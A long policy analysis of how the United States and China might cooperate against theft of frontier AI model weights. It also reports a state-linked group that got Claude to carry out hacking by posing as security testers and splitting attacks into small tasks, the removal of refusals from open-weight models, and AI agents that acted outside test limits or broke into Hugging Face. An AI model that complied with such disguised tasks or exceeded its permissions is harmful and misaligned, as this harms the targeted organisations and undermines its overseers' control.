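Suppose a gang copies a one-terabyte model from an American developer to a server it rented in China. The developer notices the transfer and calls the FBI.

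Under the agreement of 2000, the United States can make an urgent first request by telephone or email if China accepts it, and must confirm it in writing within 15 days. The FBI could also try the old hotline, or the incident channel if the governments have built it and it covers theft. The main obstacle at this stage is the information the United States would have to disclose, rather than the law. The request must summarise the facts and describe the evidence sought and, as far as possible, the place to be searched, so the Chinese government would learn that a working copy of an American frontier model was on a particular machine in its territory.

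The developer may prefer to say nothing about what was stolen, and the FBI may agree. The FBI could describe the file only as stolen commercial data, but then the Chinese police would have no special reason to hurry, and they might feel deceived when they learned what the file was.

The agreement does little to stop intelligence agencies from using seized evidence. A country that requests evidence may use it only for the case it named, unless the other country consents. The country that seizes the evidence must keep the request confidential if asked, but the agreement does not limit what it does with the material. Chinese police could therefore pass the weights to the Ministry of State Security without breaching the agreement. That ministry also took part in the cybercrime dialogue, so it would have learned immediately of any request made there.

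Silence has a price too, because the gang keeps the model and Chinese spies may find it anyway. Let D be the damage the gang would do, r the share of it that Chinese help would prevent, V the cost to the United States of China getting the weights, and f the chance that China would get them without the call. If the call made it certain that China got them, calling would be worthwhile when

r × D > (1 − f) × V

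If D is $5 billion, V is $4 billion and f is 50%, the right-hand side is $2 billion. A call that prevented half the damage would be worth making because it would save $2.5 billion, but one that prevented a fifth would save only $1 billion and would not be worth making. These figures are invented, but r falls with every hour of delay, so a call that was worth making on the first day may not be worth making a week later.

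**Preserving the data.** Investigators need the hosting company to keep its records and stop the customer from deleting anything. The agreement has no article on preserving data. It covers freezing and seizing evidence, as far as national law permits, but that requires a fuller request. American and Chinese officials discussed an existing round-the-clock contact network in June 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), but they did not announce that China would join.

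Meanwhile, over a one-gigabit connection, the gang could send out a complete copy every 2.2 hours.

| Time until police cut the connection | Complete copies the server could send |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 |
| 1 day | 10 |
| 1 week | 75 |
| 15 days | 162 |

A careful gang would send only two or three copies, because each buyer can resell the model. Even so, a response within a day would probably be too slow, though it would be very fast for two police forces that rarely work together on hacking.

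Hacking and theft of trade secrets are crimes in China, so Beijing could not easily reject a US request for evidence against a gang that stole model weights on the ground that the gang had broken no Chinese law. It could still refuse on security grounds, or delay by saying that its own investigation came first. If it did help, normal police practice would create another copy of the weights, because investigators usually copy a suspect's entire disk and examine the copy to avoid altering the original.

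An American official could attend the search if Chinese law allowed it, because the agreement lets the requesting country name people to be present when the other side takes evidence. The official could see what happened to a disk that day but would not know what happened afterwards.

**Arrest.** China could deport foreign members of the gang, but would have to try Chinese members itself. The Xingtai case shows that it can prosecute its own citizens on an American tip. A Chinese court would need to know what the thieves took and what it was worth, which would mean giving the court some of the developer's secrets. If the thieves also worked for a Chinese agency, the agency might protect them. The United States could then only charge them and hope that they travelled to a country willing to arrest them, as Xu Zewei allegedly did when he went to Milan.

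The agreement would not require China to delete seized weights, because it lets the country that holds seized property dispose of it under its own laws. If China did delete them, it could not prove that it had. Police would also have to find every other copy. If they had a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be 73% for three copies and 35% for ten.

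Police cooperation is unlikely to recover a stolen model, but it could put the thieves in prison before they steal another and identify some of the buyers. It works better against gangs that need to keep operating than against a lone thief who publishes the weights right away.

### A Chinese model on an American server

If the gang stole unpublished weights from a Chinese laboratory and kept them in the United States, the police could act faster. American law lets investigators order a hosting company to preserve a customer's records for 90 days without a judge's approval, so they could secure the server's records the same day China's request reached the right office. Federal judges can then issue search warrants on behalf of a foreign government.

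China might not send a request, or might include too little information in it. A Chinese developer that reported the theft would be telling its own government about a security failure, and Chinese officials would then have to decide what to tell the Americans. They too would fear, with good reason, that the weights would be used for intelligence. The FBI is an intelligence agency as well as a police force, and the agreement restricts its use of seized weights no more than it restricts use by the Chinese police. If Chinese developers had distilled American models, Beijing might also worry that investigators would look for signs of it in the weights.

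American officials would have their own doubts about a request to search a Chinese engineer's home in California. It would remind them of cases since 2020 in which US prosecutors have charged people with harassing Chinese expatriates to make them return home, as part of a campaign that Beijing presents as a hunt for corrupt fugitives. The Justice Department could refuse the request if it thought the charge was political, and an American judge would want evidence that a theft had taken place.

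Suspects would be easier to arrest in the United States, because prosecutors could charge them there with hacking or possessing stolen trade secrets. But the trial would be more public than one in China. The defence could demand details of the model, and the agreement allows the United States to disclose evidence from China if the US Constitution requires it in a criminal trial. A Chinese developer might give up the case to avoid such disclosure. Without the developer's testimony, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the file was a secret, or even that it belonged to the developer.

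Deletion would be no more certain in the United States than in China. An American court could order the government to destroy the seized disks, but Chinese officials would have to take the government's word that no agency had kept a copy. Washington would have less reason to keep one if American models were still ahead. The legal route is quickest for stolen Chinese models seized in the United States, which are likely to be less dangerous than stolen American ones.

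## How published weights and misused access limit what theft prevention achieves

Criminals and terrorists can use a powerful AI model without stealing its weights. They can download an open-weight model for free, or open an account with a developer under a false name and pay for a better one. Guarding unpublished weights therefore keeps a capability from them only until someone publishes a model that has it, and only if the developer's other safeguards stop them from using it through an account.

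### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measures only hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers both general ability and hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer figure for hacking, from October.

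| Tester and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | best available | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | best available | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

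The Beijing company Z.ai makes both GLM models. AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and its higher one from simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones", the 32-step network, than a model released seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch used different tests, so its October figure is not evidence that the gap widened again.

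An open-weight model may complete a task once long before it can do so reliably. Kimi K3 completed the multi-step test "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had completed three runs in ten. But K3 reached only step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did about 20 times.

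A gang can afford many attempts. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models they resembled. But on a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures suggest, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. CAISI found some evidence for this when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai claimed that the model's programming ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI had kept private. Its successor, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one hacking test, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026),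 but Epoch's broader measure put it six to seven months behind. This problem affects AISI's figures less, because AISI builds its own tests.

### How long security keeps an ability out of reach

What a thief gains from stealing a model, compared with waiting for a published one, is

time gained = months until someone publishes an equal model − months until the thief has the stolen copy running

Both periods start when the developer finishes training. Suppose the developer tests a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release. A thief who has a stolen copy running three months after training ends gets that capability five months early, while one who takes eight months gains nothing. The published lags are measured from release, so they leave out the time when a model exists only inside the company.

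During those months the stolen model would be considerably better than anything the thief could download. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 6.5-month lag means the stolen model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best downloadable model can.

Securing one model's weights sometimes delays rogue actors very little, because another company soon publishes a similar model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 security standard because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Six days later DeepSeek published an updated version of R1, and Epoch's index of general ability puts the two models about one point apart, well within the margin of error. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* uses this pair to argue that one company can withhold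 what another publishes. But general ability is a poor guide to skill with pathogens, so R1 may have been much less useful to someone making a weapon.

Security matters far more if nobody publishes an equally capable model. The next table again uses an invented yearly chance of theft of 10% without better security and 1% with it. The last row is for an ability that all developers withhold for five years.

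| Time until someone publishes an equal model | Chance of theft before then, at 10% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 months | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 10% | 1% |
| 5 years | 41% | 4.9% |

With a seven-month lag, better security lowers the chance of an early leak by about 5 percentage points. If developers withhold the ability for five years, better security lowers that chance by 36 points. Withholding also depends on security, because without it the ability still has a 41% chance of leaking.

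### Misuse through ordinary accounts

The best-documented misuse of a frontier model so far required only user accounts. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002. In November it announced that it had high confidence the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

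Claude then searched the networks of about 30 targets for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic is the only source for these details, and it published little technical evidence that outsiders could check.

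Better protection of the weights would not have stopped GTG-1002. But Anthropic could see the traffic, and over ten days it banned the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody can do this when a group runs a downloaded model. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Axios describes an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. No comparable attack with stolen frontier weights is publicly known, though investigators would find one harder to recognise.

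### How the safeguards compare

People who download GLM-5.2 face weaker safeguards than customers of American developers. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when the testers, without stating a malicious purpose, asked it to turn ten known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored how full the answers were, not whether they were correct.

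The comparison is less useful for judging how carefully each country's developers train their models. The American models were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested with their outside classifiers switched on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters Z.ai applies for its customers. A test of American open-weight models would be fairer. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls Chinese open models riskier than American ones because Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably, but part of that difference may also come from filters outside the models.

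The refusals trained into an open-weight model do little to stop a determined group. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Removing dangerous material from the training data should hold up better, because the model never learns it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balanced cost and effect well but could not eliminate the risk.

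### Why both governments favour open weights

The US government wants the world to build on American models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 attributed "geostrategic value" to open models, and the United States does not restrict their release (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further, proposing that American laboratories regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk tests, in return for legal protection when they cooperate against theft and distillation.

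American policy is much looser for published models than for closed ones. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it has since lifted the order for Fable 5. In August the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme therefore leaves out the models a terrorist could get most easily, although CAISI still tests some of them after release. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that the White House has also considered banning particular Chinese models. A ban could stop American companies from using a model but would not remove a gang's copy.

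Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* suggests that the limits on closed models pushed customers towards Chinese open ones. It reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the limits began only in June, so most of that fall must have had another cause, probably price.

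Beijing supports open weights partly in response to American export controls. Open weights have encouraged innovation at home and let Chinese models spread abroad, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's national model, for example, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

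Published weights help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

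### China's turn towards limits

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI, including some model weights. It cited the danger that non-state actors or other malicious groups would attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This aim is close to the one Bessent announced in May, though Beijing presented the controls as a national measure, not as part of any agreement with Washington.

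The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and only four had reached the second. It classes these controls as mainly protecting intellectual property, so fear of terrorists may not be the main motive.

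It is unclear how much China's proposed export controls would limit publication. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. Open-source exports could also receive automatic licences. The controls would not cover services that foreigners use through an account, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A gang could therefore still use a Chinese model through an account even if it could not download the weights.

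Some developers have already begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Commercial motives may explain part of this. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba first kept a top model closed months earlier, apparently for business reasons.

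### Whether the two governments should discuss open weights

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Both governments value them, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against them. Researchers anywhere can also inspect published weights, so neither government would have to rely on the other's claims about a model. They suggest starting with a technical working group and later agreeing on standards for high-risk models.

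MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep open-source policy out of the talks. Nearly all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see American pressure for limits as a hidden attempt to hold its industry back. Washington would also be asking for limits it does not impose at home. MacCarthy and Schonander do favour joint technical work on making open models safer, so the two pairs disagree mainly about shared standards.

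A test that finds a dangerous ability after publication comes too late, which weakens Loke and Casper's point about inspection. To be useful, the test must come before publication, when the weights are as secret as those of any closed model. But a promise not to publish models with certain abilities would still be easier to check than a promise to guard weights, because everyone can see whether a developer has published a model, while neither government can see how well the other's laboratories guard their weights.

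China's October proposal suggests that Beijing may restrict some releases for its own reasons, which strengthens the case for leaving the subject out of the talks. American demands could make those restrictions harder to adopt by making them look like a concession.

### What weight security is still worth

For most criminals, stealing a frontier model offers a few months' advantage over using a free one. Preventing the theft delays them by those months, which helps defenders only if security fixes reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them.

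Weight security matters most for abilities that developers choose not to publish, and Chinese developers may be withholding more of them. A developer that removes hacking skills from a model before publishing it may keep a version that still has them for its own use, and a thief would want that version. The United States therefore has more reason to care about security at Chinese laboratories than it did when they published nearly everything.

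Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model could match its hacking ability in December or January. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities, so this estimate doesn't cover biology, where a leak could do the most harm. Dawn reports that Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania expects China to keep models of this level closed if it considers them risky. If a Chinese developer publishes one anyway, terrorists and criminals will have little reason to steal Mythos 5 for hacking, however well Anthropic guards it.

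## What the two states could do together, and what each step would reveal

The United States and China could help each other keep dangerous weights from terrorists without access to each other's models. Most of the proposed measures require only a national rule, a public promise or a short message. A rival can still learn something useful from these, so the two governments have to weigh the protection each measure offers against what it reveals.

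### The risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Governments coordinate when they agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as 27 countries and the European Union did when they signed a ministerial statement on AI in Seoul in 2024. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in testing OpenAI's o1 model.

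Either kind carries four risks when the partner is a rival:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a safety technique and also made them more useful.
- It may help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It may expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

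Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared protocols and research on verification carry less risk than shared computing infrastructure or joint model evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification checks an existing claim, so it need not uncover anything new. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way, letting members fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluation is riskier because methods that draw out a model's best performance can also help improve the model. The researchers relied on judgement rather than measurement and did not try to weigh the benefits.

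They discuss weight security only briefly, as one possible subject for shared protocols. They suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defences secret, as countries already do with encryption standards. They also propose joint research on encrypting very large models, on hardware that protects the keys, and on ways for an outsider to confirm that a developer protects its weights adequately without seeing them.

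The joint research is riskier than the standards because it produces new knowledge, whereas protocols rate well because they record existing knowledge. An outside check could reveal which security systems a laboratory uses, and a partner who helped build the checking tool could hide a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code for such tools and paying people to find flaws in it.

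The first two risks almost disappear for weight security in general, because guarding a model better does not make it more capable. The other two remain. The framework leaves out the fact that better security would also make each government's own spying harder.

### Six measures

| Measure | Kind of cooperation | What a government discloses | How a rival could exploit it | Effect on terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
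| Parallel national security standards | coordination | the text of its rules | push for rules that favour its own suppliers | theft becomes harder |
| Warnings about criminal groups | limited collaboration | what it knows about a group, and perhaps how | learn to avoid detection | police and developers stop known groups sooner |
| Notice of a stolen model | limited collaboration | a laboratory's failure and the existence of a loose copy | look for the copy | likely targets have time to prepare |
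| Promise not to shelter or buy from thieves | coordination | nothing | buy in secret | thieves have fewer customers and refuges |
| Exchange of general security practice | limited collaboration | methods it knows, and hints about those it uses | study the hints | later thefts become harder |
| Joint exercises | collaboration | who makes decisions, and how quickly | plan around the response | governments respond faster to a real theft |

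Parallel standards would do the most against terrorists, because they could prevent theft. Each government would require its own developers to protect unpublished weights, perhaps to RAND's SL3. Both countries would gain, especially from improvements at the less secure laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues think governments can agree more easily on results than on methods. US export controls would prevent many Chinese developers from meeting a rule that required a particular American chip. A rule that specified the class of attacker the weights must withstand would avoid this problem.

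Cheating on standards would be hard to detect, because a government could pass a strict rule and never enforce it. Published penalties would be some evidence of enforcement, while a theft by a method the rule should have stopped would suggest that the rule wasn't being enforced.

Chan suggests that warnings about criminal groups include the type of activity, example prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and possible identities. The recipient gains first, and the sender gains if the recipient then acts against the group. Prompts are the riskiest item to share, because one that got past a model's safeguards might work for anyone who read it, but a description of the prompt would usually be enough.

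The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, saying it had seen no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. Beijing still calls it a threat, and might use the channel to ask about Uyghur exiles' accounts. Warnings about conduct, such as an attempt to buy weights, would cause fewer disputes than lists of names. Neither side could easily tell if the other was withholding warnings, but it would notice if the ones it received were always stale or useless.

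A promise not to shelter thieves or buy from them would have to cover every thief outside the government's own agencies, or contract hackers would escape it. The United States would gain more at first because its laboratories hold the most valuable weights. China's gain would grow as its developers published fewer of their best models. Sheltering would sometimes be visible, for example if one government named a suspect to the other and the suspect stayed free and kept working, but a secret purchase might never come to light. The promise would work best against gangs and brokers that steal weights to sell them. It would not affect a terrorist who wanted to use a stolen model himself or an insider who posted one online.

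The two states could exchange security practices such as vetting staff, limiting outgoing data and requiring several people to approve a transfer. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Security methods pass this test easily because they add nothing to a model's abilities.

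The methods that are safest to share are mostly public already, in documents such as RAND's report and the draft standard for SL5. American laboratories often want to keep the unpublished methods secret. American officials faced a similar choice over whether to share old or new locks for nuclear weapons with China, and refused to share either. The less secure side would learn more from an exchange, while the other would benefit mainly from its rival's improved security. A delegation that shared nothing would soon be noticed, but one that came to study the other side's defences might be hard to distinguish from one that was simply paying attention.

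Each side gathers intelligence from talks, even when both behave well. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior US export control attaché in Beijing, said in July that talking to Chinese officials shows Washington where China is succeeding and failing in AI, and helps it understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably expect the same benefits.

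In a joint exercise, officials would practise responding to an invented theft. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises, and Qi Haotian suggests starting with scenario discussions in Track 2 dialogues. Each government would reveal less about how it makes decisions if both ran the same scenario at home and shared only a few lessons. But a parallel exercise would not test whether the other side answers a call. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Both sides would benefit from finding such problems early, though if a government took part insincerely, that might not become clear until a real theft.

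### A laboratory finds its weights gone

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model to a rented server in a third country. Nothing shows who took them, and the thief could be a gang, an insider, North Korea or Chinese intelligence.

The US government can warn China only if the laboratory reports the theft. If laboratories had to report thefts only after someone was harmed, the warning would come too late, because the thief might already have sold many copies. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, counts stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury.

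American AI companies already have categories for what a warning could contain. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* describes how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides the information its members share into dangerous capabilities, threats of unauthorised access, and weaknesses in models. Washington could use similar categories and release the information in stages.

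| When | What Washington tells Beijing | What Beijing could do to help | What else Beijing learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | an unknown thief may have a model that is very good at hacking, and certain systems are most at risk | alert banks, hospitals and its own laboratories | an American laboratory has lost a model |
| First week | server addresses and other traces of the thief | search its networks, watch criminal markets and question its contractors | how much American investigators can see |
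| After someone traces a copy to China | the copy's location, in a legal request | seize the server and arrest suspects | where to find the weights |

Washington need not name the laboratory in its first message or say when the laboratory discovered the theft. It also should not describe the security flaw the thief used, because Chinese spies could use it against any American laboratory that had not yet fixed it. Chinese laboratories might have the same flaw and would benefit from knowing about it, so Washington could share the details once the American laboratories had fixed it.

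The hardest question is what to do if China may be the thief. Let s be the chance that it is, and A the cost to the United States of alerting it that investigators have noticed. If China is innocent, let B be what the United States gains from the warning and W what it loses because Chinese spies start looking for the weights. Sending the warning is worthwhile if

(1 − s) × (B − W) > s × A, or s < (B − W) ÷ (B − W + A)

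Suppose a detailed warning would bring $500 million in benefits and cost $200 million if China were innocent and investigated, but would bring no benefits and cost $300 million if China were the thief. The United States should then send it only if it thinks the chance that China is guilty is below 50%. A bare first-day warning might bring only $300 million in benefits if China were innocent, but it might cost just $50 million either way. It would be worth sending unless the chance of guilt exceeded about 83%. These figures are invented, but a bare warning usually costs much less than a detailed one, so the United States could reasonably send it while still suspecting China.

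One benefit to the United States is a lower risk that Beijing would blame Washington for an attack made with the stolen model. The warning might help even if China were behind the theft, because the agency that ordered it would have a reason to check whether its contractor had kept a copy.

Beijing could also misuse the warning. Its spies could try to buy the stolen model, or its officials could announce the theft to embarrass Washington. A public announcement would alert the thief to the investigation and other gangs to the chance to buy the model. But Beijing would have reason to keep quiet if it wanted Washington to warn it again.

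If a Chinese laboratory had its weights stolen, Beijing would face the same decision. It might worry less about American spies than about embarrassment, particularly if the thief had exploited a flaw that Chinese regulators had missed.

### Parallel practice, red lines or pressure

Commentators disagree about whether the two governments should promise each other anything. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some information about threats and methods. The aim is for each side to gain confidence that the other understands the dangers, without having to trust its intentions. Sheehan thinks American officials should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser export controls. He concedes that the approach may not be enough.

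MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between technical experts along similar lines, and perhaps a commitment to contact each other when something urgent happens. They would leave red lines until later. By their account, the industry analyst Paul Triolo is more ambitious. He agrees that the talks will not be arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines on several subjects, including "model theft" and use by non-state actors.

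The parallel approach suits security standards well, because each country wants to protect its own models anyway. Triolo's approach is better suited to the promise about stolen weights and to notice of a theft. A government that wanted its rival's model would have no reason of its own to refuse a copy from a thief, so it would need something in return, most obviously the other government's promise to do the same. Notice of a theft has a similar problem, because the government that sends it takes most of the risk while the recipient gets much of the benefit.

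His red line would still need a careful definition. If "model theft" included theft by intelligence agencies, each government would be promising to give up a kind of spying that it has good reason to continue and that the other would struggle to detect. They would give up less if the promise covered only theft by people outside their agencies. Zheng Lefeng suggests that the two countries first agree on red lines between themselves and then promote them in wider forums such as the United Nations.

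The strongest opposition to an early agreement comes from *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* by Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. He accepts that a terrorist's biological weapon could threaten both countries, but argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind in AI. He thinks Beijing would not agree to meaningful limits now, and that nobody could verify them if it did. He therefore wants narrow safety talks and tighter export controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18–24 months. He argues that a weaker China would have more reason to negotiate and to fear being caught cheating.

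In his essay, McGuire describes limits on both countries' AI as a possible result of later negotiations, after American pressure has changed Beijing's calculations. This is more cautious than the position MacCarthy and Schonander attribute to him, which is that the current dialogue should aim for such limits.

McGuire's argument is much stronger against limits on AI development than against guarding weights, because a Chinese developer that protected its own models could still build better ones. His doubts about verification apply to weight security too, but some measures would be useful even if neither side could verify them, such as a short warning that prompts a hospital to repair its systems. His strategy could also make theft more tempting, because a wider lead would make American weights more valuable to China.

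R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments, because the United States might restrain its own progress while China did not. That concern hardly applies to a rule requiring laboratories to secure their models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says any exchange must be reciprocal. She would include safety incidents and methods of testing models, but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, according to aisafetychina.

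Kimmel, a former American diplomat, surveyed seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six experts who worked on AI safety or in Track 2 dialogues. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance of progress in official talks. Risks from non-state actors came near the top when the two ratings were combined, along with nuclear risk and biological and other weapons threats. But the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress only on nuclear risk and on using new models to repair open-source software. With only 13 respondents, chosen mostly through one diplomat's contacts, the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think, and it included no Chinese officials. It does suggest that experienced American negotiators value work on non-state actors but doubt that talks will achieve much.

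### Who would do the work

Neither government has an office with both the technical knowledge and the authority to carry out these measures, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot give orders to developers. The NSA has more influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The Treasury leads the dialogue but has only a small AI staff.

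American politics has also affected CAISI. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing evaluations, though it published one of a Chinese model in July.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and two security ministries handle hacking and espionage. The foreign ministry can represent China abroad but cannot direct the others. The nearest thing to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. The network does not test models, although some of its members do.

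These gaps would matter less in investigating a stolen model than in a joint evaluation. The FBI and China's police ministry both have the skills and authority to investigate a break-in. They would need outside help to judge how dangerous the model was, which CAISI or the developer could provide on the American side. The greater difficulty is that, if the warning reached China's Ministry of State Security, the officials best placed to look for the thief might also be those most interested in the weights.

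In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum with four tasks: agreeing on definitions, sharing information, setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. They model it on the military maritime talks the two countries set up in 1998, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The precedent is mixed, since China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, when it also suspended police cooperation, and they did not resume until 2024.

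The forum's definition of an incident would need to explicitly include the theft of model weights. Officials might otherwise base it on this summer's events, when AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists cases involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot. A definition based on these cases could require a warning when a model broke into a company but not when someone stole the model's weights.

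### Project Glasswing and the June export order

Chinese organisations would be at a disadvantage in responding to a theft of Mythos-class weights because they lack access to the American model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none from China, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

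The exclusion has a good security reason. A model that finds flaws in a Chinese bank's software can also find them in an American bank's, and the user could pass them to Chinese intelligence. But it also leaves Chinese banks less prepared for criminals with a similar model. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported this concern before the May summit. A commentary in China-US Focus went further, treating the restricted release as a step towards American technological hegemony.

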